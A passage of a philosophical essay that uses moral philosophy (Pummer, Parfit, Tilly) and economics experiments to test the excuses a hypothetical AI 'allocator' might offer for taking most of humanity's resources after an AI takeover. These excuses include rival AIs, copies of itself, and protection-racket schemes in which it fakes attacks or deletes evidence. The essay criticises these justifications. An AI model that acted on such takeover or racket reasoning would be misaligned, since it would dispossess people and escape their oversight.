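Pummer (2019), in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*, sees two difficulties with this view. First, nobody would ever go beyond the call of duty by making a sacrifice for others, because anyone willing to make the sacrifice would be required to make it. Second, the view is harder on kind people than on selfish ones. If two people both walk away, but one was torn and would have been willing to help, only that person has done wrong. Similarly, an AI system that seriously considered helping humans could be guilty where a completely indifferent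 one was innocent.

Pummer rejects the principle that creates the problem. He imagines that by jumping into a pit of red-hot coals, you could either save a hundred children, or save them and also prevent another child from losing a foot. You may decline to jump. If you do jump, it is wrong to let the other child lose a foot for no reason. But it is absurd to conclude that if you won't save the foot, you must let the hundred children die. Pummer says instead that if you aren't going to do the best thing, you are *permitted* to do the next best thing, or nothing.

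Muñoz explains why a wrong act can be better than a permissible one. He thinks permissibility depends on both the moral reasons for an act and the sacrifices that can justify not doing it, so we can't rank our options on a single scale and permit everything above a certain point. Suppose you would lose your arms whether you saved one child or two. Saving two is better than saving one, and saving one is better than saving none. The loss of your arms can justify saving none, but it can't justify saving one instead of two, because you lose them either way. He would say the same about Bob. The cost of giving away $1,000 can excuse you from helping him, but it doesn't entitle you to exploit him.

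Kerah Gordon-Solmon reaches a similar conclusion in a paper that NYU has summarised. She adds that saving only one child wrongs the other child in particular, even though moral reasons favour saving one over saving none. The other child has a serious complaint if you give up your arms to save only one, but no complaint if you save neither.

### When leaving more costs almost nothing

So even an allocator with a right to leave humans nothing might do wrong by leaving them a little. Whether it has that right depends largely on how much it would have to give up to help them. Suppose again that the asteroid has struck, the allocator has a billion units, and it can leave humans nothing, 1 unit or 1,000. The table is based on the assumption that an agent may refuse to give up half of what it owns, but may not refuse to give up a two-thousandth or less.

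| What makes helping expensive | Cost of leaving 1 unit | Cost of leaving 1,000 | May it leave nothing? | May it leave only 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting to help at all | 500,000,001 | 500,001,000 | Yes | No |
| Nothing but the units themselves | 1 | 1,000 | No | No |
| Delivering each unit | 500,000 | 500,000,000 | No | Yes |

The first row is like the collapsing building. The allocator might have to shut down half its computers to send any help, but could then send 1,000 units almost as easily as one. It may refuse to shut them down, but if it shuts them down, it should send the 1,000. Even this "yes" is generous to the allocator. People may refuse to lose their arms to save two children, but it is much less clear that anyone may keep half their property when everybody else on Earth would otherwise die.

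The forecasts about AI takeover are closer to the second row. Christiano estimates that sparing humanity would take at most a billionth of an AI's resources. That makes it hard to excuse leaving humans only 1 unit, and just as hard to excuse leaving them nothing. An allocator that can save everyone with almost no sacrifice lacks the rescuer's right to walk away, which depends on the rescue demanding so much. Strictly speaking, Horton's principle covers only help that requires no sacrifice at all, but it would be odd if having to give up a billionth of its wealth gave an agent the right to let people starve.

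In the third row, the allocator has a good defence. It must leave 1 unit, a two-thousandth of what it has, but it doesn't have to leave more.

None of these rows describes the three-option case, where the units belong to humans. The allocator therefore can't claim a right to take everything the way a person can claim a right to keep their own arms. Pummer shows the difference by comparing the collapsing building with the gentle murder. A murderer *ought* to be gentle, whereas someone who won't save both children *may* save one but may also save neither. An allocator that won't leave humans alone is in the murderer's position, so leaving them a little is no more generous than murdering someone gently.

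### How people judge an offer by its alternatives

Economists have tested whether people care about what someone else could have offered them. In *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003) used the *ultimatum game*, where one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. The proposer can usually choose any division, but in this experiment the proposer had only two ways to divide 10 points. One was always to keep 8 points and offer 2, and the experimenters varied the other.

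| Proposer's other option | Who would get what | Responders who rejected 8/2 |
|---|---|---|
| An equal split | Proposer 5, responder 5 | 44.4% |
| A split that favours the responder | Proposer 2, responder 8 | 26.7% |
| The same split again | Proposer 8, responder 2 | 18.0% |
| Everything for the proposer | Proposer 10, responder 0 | 8.9% |

The offer was the same every time, and rejecting it always meant giving up 2 points. Yet responders were five times as likely to reject it when the proposer could have split the money equally as when the only alternative was to leave them nothing. They also rejected it less often when the alternative would have left the proposer with just 2 points than when an equal split was possible, perhaps because they didn't expect the proposer to sacrifice that much. Falk and colleagues conclude that what each person ends up with can't explain such behaviour on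 its own. But outcomes seem to matter too, since 18% rejected the offer even when the proposer had no real choice.

An allocator that says humans would otherwise have had nothing is describing the bottom row. But in the three-option case, it could also have left humans alone, so the top row applies too. No game in the experiment let the proposer choose among an equal split, an unequal split and taking everything.

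The experiment also can't separate what a proposer *could* have done from what they *would* have done. With only two options, the rejected one is both what the proposer could have chosen and what they would have chosen if the other had been unavailable. To test the allocator's argument, the experimenters would have to offer all three options and tell responders which one was the proposer's second choice.

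### What people do when they are allowed to take

A worse option also affects the people who give. In a *dictator game*, one player decides how to divide some money and the other has no say. For *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, List (2007) ran the game with students at the University of Maryland. Both players got $5, and the dictator got another $5 and could pass on any part of it. List then let some dictators take money from the other player as well. In a final version, both players first earned their money by sorting mail for a charity for half an hour.

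| What the dictator could do | Number of dictators | Gave something | Average transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 24 | 71% | $1.33 given |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 given |
| Give or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | $2.48 taken |
| Give or take up to $5, with earned money | 47 | 6% | $1.00 taken |

Just adding the option to take a dollar halved the proportion of dictators who gave anything. Nicholas Bardsley had found much the same in an earlier experiment, where dictators could give up to seven units and, in one version, could also take up to two.

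List suggests that the options change what people think others expect of them. Giving nothing looks completely selfish when it is the worst you can do, but it looks like restraint when you could have taken the other person's money. Norcross argued that adding worse buttons to the panel shouldn't change how we judge the person pressing them. He may be right about how we should judge, but worse options clearly change how people behave.

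The last row of the table is more encouraging for humans, because when both players had earned their money, 66% of dictators neither gave nor took anything and only 28% took some. People seem to treat earned money as belonging to whoever earned it, and humans would want an allocator to think the same about their 100 units. Even when the money was unearned, some dictators who could take it took less than they could.

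These dictators weren't judging anyone, but in *Tainted Altruism* (2014), George Newman and Daylian Cain asked people to morally judge someone who does good for selfish reasons. In one of their four experiments, a man hoped to win a woman's affection by volunteering where she worked. Participants who read that she worked at a homeless shelter rated him as less moral than those who read that she worked at a coffee shop, although his motive was the same and his work at the shelter did some good. If the non-worseness claim is true, this kind of judgement is a mistake.

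Newman and Cain think this happens because people compare the man at the shelter with someone who helps for unselfish reasons, but don't think to compare the man at the coffee shop with a volunteer. In another experiment, the researchers described a company that profited from a charity campaign. People thought better of the company when reminded that it didn't have to give anything.

So reminding people of a worse alternative can work, and an allocator would have a reason to do it. The company's reminder was fair because it really was free to give nothing, whereas an allocator that tells humans it could have taken everything is reminding them of something it had no right to do.

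### When the giver chooses the alternatives

These results show that people's sense of fairness depends on the alternatives, so anyone who judges fairness only by final shares has to explain why so many people are wrong. The results may also help predict when humans would refuse to cooperate with an AI system, which matters if the system needs their help. But they don't establish what is fair. Responders' choices don't determine whether the offer of 2 points was fair, even though 91% accepted it in one game and 44% rejected it in another. The responders may have been angry, generous or just unwilling to lose 2 points.

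The experimenters also fixed the alternatives in all of these studies. A proposer who could offer only 8/2 or 10/0 hadn't chosen those limits, so it made sense for responders to be lenient. That reason for leniency may not apply to an AI allocator, which could have removed the better options itself.

A small change to the ultimatum game would test how people respond when an allocator removes its own fairer options. The proposer would start with three options, 5/5, 8/2 and 10/0, and could cross out 5/5 in front of the responder before choosing. If only about 9% of responders then rejected 8/2, an allocator could win acceptance by removing fairer options. If 44% or more rejected it, responders would be judging the offer against the options the proposer started with.

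## What if other AI systems would have taken everything?

An allocator might say that it never planned to take everything, and that it took 99 of the 100 units and left humans 1 because a rival AI system was about to take them all. This is a better excuse than the one in the three-option case, because the allocator can't change the rival's plans simply by changing its own mind. It can therefore treat the rival's intention as a fact, whereas Cohen's kidnapper couldn't treat his own intention as one.

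People often accept excuses like this. Immerman imagines dislocating a pedestrian's shoulder while pulling her out of the path of a drunk driver. He has benefited her overall because he saved her life, and he thinks this would still be true if he had pushed her so hard that she broke both legs.

The counterfactual comparative account gives the same result, but it does so regardless of who would have done the worse thing. The do-nothing account does distinguish a danger the agent would have caused from one that comes from someone else, but it can also imply that people who are plainly not rescuers did no harm. In Johansson and Risberg's case of the two violent brothers, it implies that Bobby Knight doesn't harm Phil because Billy would have choked Phil anyway, just as the car would have hit the pedestrian anyway.

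### Rescuers and takers who arrive first

One difference is that the pedestrian's injury was part of saving her, whereas Bobby didn't need to choke Phil to keep him away from Billy. He could have pointed out the library.

Suppose the allocator needs 30 of the humans' units to build defences against its rival. Taking those 30 is like dislocating the shoulder. If it then takes another 69 for itself, that is like the choking, because humans would have been just as safe if they had kept them. An allocator that can guard the humans' 1 remaining unit against a rival may well be able to guard 70.

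On Immerman's account, the extra 69 isn't necessarily a harm. He imagines that he and Rivaille belong to rival mafia organisations and both have orders to kill a politician, Paul. He kills Paul, knowing that Rivaille would otherwise have done it. Since Paul would have died anyway, the killing didn't harm him on this account. Immerman thinks this holds even if he could have warned the police, because a warning would have benefited Paul, and failing to benefit someone isn't harming them. Similarly, an allocator that saved 1 unit when it could have saved 70 would only have benefited humans less than it could have.

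If the allocator builds the defences on Monday and takes the 69 units on Tuesday, humans would have kept 70 had it done nothing on Tuesday, so taking the units harms them by 69. It is hard to believe that the allocator could avoid this harm by doing both at once.

It also matters what the allocator would have done without a rival. A rescuer would have left humans alone, and has no reason to keep their units once the danger has passed. An allocator that wanted the units anyway just got to them first. Even one that would never have stolen anything could exploit the danger by demanding too much in return for its help, as Zimmerman's second factory owner exploits a castaway he didn't kidnap.

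### When everyone can blame someone else

Suppose three AI systems each take 33 units, leaving humans 1, and any of them would have taken all 99 if the other two had held back. Each can truthfully say that humans would have been no better off without it, yet together they have taken 99 units.

This is a case of *overdetermination*, where several acts cause a result that would still have happened if any one of them had not occurred. Parfit (1984), in *Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, imagines that X and Y shoot him at the same moment, and that either shot alone would have killed him. He accepts that neither X nor Y harms him in the sense that matters morally, since neither leaves him worse off than he would otherwise have been.

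He defends this use of the word with a case about benefits. You can save either J's life or K's arm. Someone else will certainly save J if you don't, but nobody else can save K's arm. You should save the arm, because your saving J would make no difference to J. By the same reasoning, an allocator that leaves humans 1 unit can't claim to have benefited them if a rival would also have left them 1.

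Parfit thinks it would be absurd to conclude that X and Y did nothing wrong. He says an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that *together* harm someone, even if it harms no one by itself. The group responsible is the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. This leaves out Fred Astaire, since Parfit would have lived if X and Y alone had acted differently. It includes all three AI systems, because any one of them would have taken the 99 units by itself.

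Two of Parfit's other cases show when an agent can blame someone else. In both, X tricks Parfit into drinking poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. In the first, Y kills him painlessly before the poison works, and Parfit says that X and Y together harm him. In the second, Y can save someone else's life only by doing something that will also kill Parfit at once, and does it because Parfit is about to die anyway. Here only X harms him, because Y would not have killed him if X had not poisoned him. An allocator that takes units only because a rival has made their loss unavoidable is like Y in the second case, while one that would have taken them anyway is like Y in the first.

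But a rival that only *planned* to take everything may not belong to any harmful group, since it hasn't done anything yet, just as Rivaille never touched Paul. We could count Rivaille's accepting the order, or the rival's preparations, as part of what the two agents in each case did together, but then it matters a great deal how far the preparations had gone.

### Does the group make a difference?

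Feit's account of *plural harm* extends Parfit's idea from people's acts to events in general. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2023), in *Plural harm*, compare it to pearls that together form a circle, although no single pearl does.

Petersson (2018), in *Over-Determined Harms and Harmless Pluralities*, objects that in these cases the group makes no difference either. His example is a journal that rejects his paper after two bad reviews, when one would have been enough. If the reviewers hadn't *both* recommended rejection, one of them still would have. Likewise, if the three AI systems hadn't all taken units, one or two of them would still have taken 99. We can conclude that the group did harm only if we imagine that none of them took anything, which isn't what would have happened.

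Petersson therefore keeps the counterfactual comparative account and concludes that neither the individuals nor the group harmed anyone in such cases. But he thinks people can share responsibility for a loss they helped cause, even if it would have happened without them. Each of the three AI systems holds 33 of the humans' units, so it can hardly deny that it helped cause their loss.

Plural harm is also hard to apply to larger groups. Jedenheim Edling (2021), in *A new principle of plural harm*, describes a platform that will kill a hundred miners if at least two people stand on it. Three people stand on it, but any two would have been enough, so there is no single smallest group to blame. The same problem would arise if it took two AI systems to overpower humans and three joined in. Feit solves this problem by combining the pairs, so that all three people together harm the miners.

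Carlson and colleagues argue that combining harms leads to a contradiction. Someone with a terrible headache takes two painkillers. Either one alone would have cured him without side effects, but taking both also gives him heartburn. He would have been better off without the first pill, and also without the second, so each harms him, and Feit's account implies that they harm him together. But if he had taken neither, he would still have the headache, so together they also benefit him overall. Carlson and colleagues find the same fault in Jedenheim Edling's own version.

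Another of their objections, more relevant here, uses a case in which X shoots Z dead and Y, who would otherwise have killed Z, then shoots the body. These accounts imply that the two shots together harm Z, although the second had no effect on him. They would likewise imply that a rival belongs to the group that harmed humans if it tried to take their units after the allocator had taken them all. The rival may deserve blame for trying, but it took nothing, because the allocator already had the units.

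### How sure does the allocator have to be?

Parfit later withdrew his appeal to groups. In *What We Together Do* (1988), a rough draft, he argues that we can explain these cases by what each person had reason to expect. If X and Y shoot at the same moment by coincidence, each has reason to think he is ending someone's life, so each acts wrongly. If they agree to shoot and neither would have done so alone, each acts wrongly by agreeing, because his agreement makes it likely that the other will shoot.

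Suppose they have no agreement, and each expects the other to shoot. Parfit says each should still hold back if there is any chance that the other will too, as long as holding back can't make things worse. But holding back can make things worse when an allocator would leave humans 1 unit, because they lose that unit as well if its rival doesn't hold back. Parfit compares this position to standing on the lower of two peaks, where moving alone takes you downhill but moving together could take you higher.

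In such cases, he recommends doing whatever has the best expected result. Suppose the allocator can secure 1 unit for humans by taking 99, or leave them alone and hope that its rival does the same. If the chance of that is *p*, leaving humans alone gives them an expected 100 × *p* units. This is more than 1 unit whenever *p* is above 1%, so the allocator can justify taking 99 this way only if it is at least 99% sure that its rival would take everything.

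The more the allocator leaves for humans, the less sure it needs to be that its rival would have taken everything. If it leaves 20 units, being 80% sure is enough. If it takes only the 30 units it needs for defence and leaves 70, being 30% sure is enough. These figures count every unit as equally valuable, which is a little unfair to the allocator, since humans might prefer a guaranteed unit that keeps them alive to a small chance of 100. But an allocator that leaves very little still needs very good evidence about its rival.

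The AI might also be able to talk to its rival. In his 1984 chapter, Parfit says that someone who has made the best choice given what others do should also ask whether they could have persuaded the group to do something better. If two AI systems could have agreed to leave humans alone but neither suggested it, neither can use the other as an excuse.

If there is no chance that the rival will hold back, Parfit thinks blame may depend on why each agent acted. In one of his examples, Y poisons a man's water bottle before he crosses a desert, and Z punctures it. The man dies of thirst. If Z was trying to save him from the poison, and hoped he would reach an oasis in time, we would call this a failed rescue. Parfit says we shouldn't call the same act a killing just because Z had a bad motive. He may be right about what counts as killing, but someone deciding whether to trust Z again would want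 to know the motive.

### When the rivals are copies

An allocator may find its rivals easy to predict because they are copies of itself. Suppose two copies of one model have the same information and always make the same choice. Each takes part of the humans' units, and each says that the other would have taken them if it hadn't.

If the two copies always make the same choice, it is misleading to say "another would have done it." Had the model decided to leave humans alone, *both* copies would have done so. The model's own decision therefore creates the alternative. Petersson's objection doesn't apply either. Petersson accepts that two accomplices can make a difference together if neither would have acted without the other, and here neither copy takes anything unless both do.

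The allocator could reply that the copies don't affect each other, so if a hardware fault had stopped one, the other would have gone on taking units. That is true, and decision theorists disagree about whether an agent should treat its copies' choices as fixed when it makes its own. But humans are asking why the model decided to take their units, not what would have happened if one computer had broken down, and neither copy can explain that decision by pointing to the other.

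Real copies might have different instructions or information, so their choices might not always match. Suppose that when one copy leaves humans alone, the other does the same in 95% of cases. If we can use that figure to estimate *p*, humans can expect 95 units when a copy leaves them alone, far more than the 1 unit it would otherwise secure for them. Someone who thinks only causal influence matters would reject this estimate, but could still blame whoever gave both copies the same goals, since that person could have changed what both copies did.

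### When the allocator made its rivals more dangerous

Even independent rivals can be more dangerous because of something the allocator did. It might have sold them weapons, or started a race for resources that frightened them into joining.

Suppose there was originally a 10% chance that rivals would take all 100 units, so humans would keep 90 on average. The allocator's conduct raised that chance to 90%, which reduced humans' expected holdings to 10. The allocator now offers protection that guarantees them 20.

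| Comparison | Humans' expected units | Effect of ending with 20 |
|---|---|---|
| The danger just before the guarantee | 10 | +10 |
| The danger before the allocator's earlier conduct | 90 | −70 |

The guarantee benefits humans, and they should accept it if they can't get anything better. But the allocator first reduced the amount they could expect by 80 units, then gave back 10. It also can't blame its rivals for the whole danger. If its conduct only added to the risk and never prevented an attack, eight out of nine attacks would not have happened without that conduct.

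Responsibility is harder to divide when several AI systems raised the danger. Suppose eight of them each raised it by 10 percentage points, and then one offered the guarantee of 20 units. Without that system, the danger would have been 80%, and humans could have expected the same amount. It can truthfully say that it has left humans no worse off than if it had never existed, even though the eight together have reduced what humans can expect from 90 units to 20.

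Immerman leaves open how to divide responsibility for this kind of harm. In one case, he imagines giving a witness a toxin that causes unconsciousness, after which his partner stabs the witness to death. The stabbing would have been more painful without the toxin, and the toxin would have caused an agonising death without the stabbing, so each act spares the witness something worse. He says the two acts together plainly harmed the witness, but he isn't sure whether each act was harmful or how much of the harm to assign to each.

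Dividing the danger among more systems doesn't remove it. If 800 systems each raised it by a tenth of a percentage point, humans would lose only a tenth of a unit on average because of each one. Parfit warns against ignoring such small effects. In his example, nuclear engineers disregard a one-in-a-million daily risk of catastrophe from each component. With enough components and reactors, a catastrophe would happen fairly soon.

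Blame also depends on what the allocator could have known. Suppose it built a large data centre for harmless reasons and had no way of knowing that this would alarm its rivals. It still made humans worse off, but it is less to blame than if it had armed the rivals in order to sell protection.

### Protection rackets

In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, the sociologist Tilly (1985) distinguishes racketeers from legitimate protectors. A racketeer creates a danger and then charges people for reducing it. A protector is legitimate if it provides needed protection against a danger it has little control over, especially if it charges no more than its competitors. Tilly thinks many governments have been closer to racketeers than they admit, because they exaggerated or provoked foreign threats.

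He treats the difference as a matter of degree. A mobster who takes money from a brothel may really be its best protection against the police. The allocator in the last example is also a mixed case, since a 10% danger existed before it did anything.

Even a protector that guards against a danger it didn't create can charge too much. Tilly describes an example from the economic historian Frederic Lane, in which a prince needs 50 million pounds to protect his subjects and keep them in line, but collects 75 million in taxes. Lane calls the extra 25 million "tribute". If an allocator takes 99 units for defences that require 30, its tribute is 69.

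Tribute can be hard to spot, because a protector can exaggerate its costs. According to Lane, citizens who controlled their government would want to keep both costs and tribute low, whereas managers who owned it would raise their own wages, which would drive up its costs. Similarly, an AI system that answered to nobody might say that all its new computers were necessary for defence. Humans could compare its price with what other protectors charge, but there might not be any others. Lane thought protection tends towards monopoly, because competition in the use of violence usually makes protection more expensive.

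Several kinds of evidence would help humans find out what sort of protector they have:

| What to check | Suggests an independent danger | Suggests a racket |
|---|---|---|
| When the danger began | Before the allocator became involved | After it arrived, or after humans refused its terms |
| Whom the rivals attack | Anyone with weak defences | Mainly people who haven't paid |
| Who supplies the rivals | Someone unconnected with the allocator | The allocator, with money, computers or copies of its own model |
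| What happens when the danger falls | The allocator charges less or returns units | It keeps charging the same, or a new danger appears |
| Whether humans can protect themselves | The allocator helps them or lets them try | It stops them |

None of this evidence is conclusive by itself. An honest protector might arrive because the danger had grown, and rivals might attack people who hadn't paid because nobody was defending them. The supply of weapons and computers is probably the best thing to investigate, since attackers who seemed independent have often had powerful backers. Tilly notes that cities supported pirates in the sixteenth century, and that states at war commissioned privateers and hired bandits to raid their enemies.

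To check the allocator's claim, humans would need records that the allocator might control, and it could fake an attack or delete evidence of its payments. They could stop paying and see what happened, but if the danger were real, they might lose everything. It would be safer to leave 5 of their units outside the allocator's protection. If nobody took them for several years, the danger was probably smaller than the allocator had said, unless 5 units were too few to interest a rival. If somebody did take them, humans would still have to find out who had sent the attackers.
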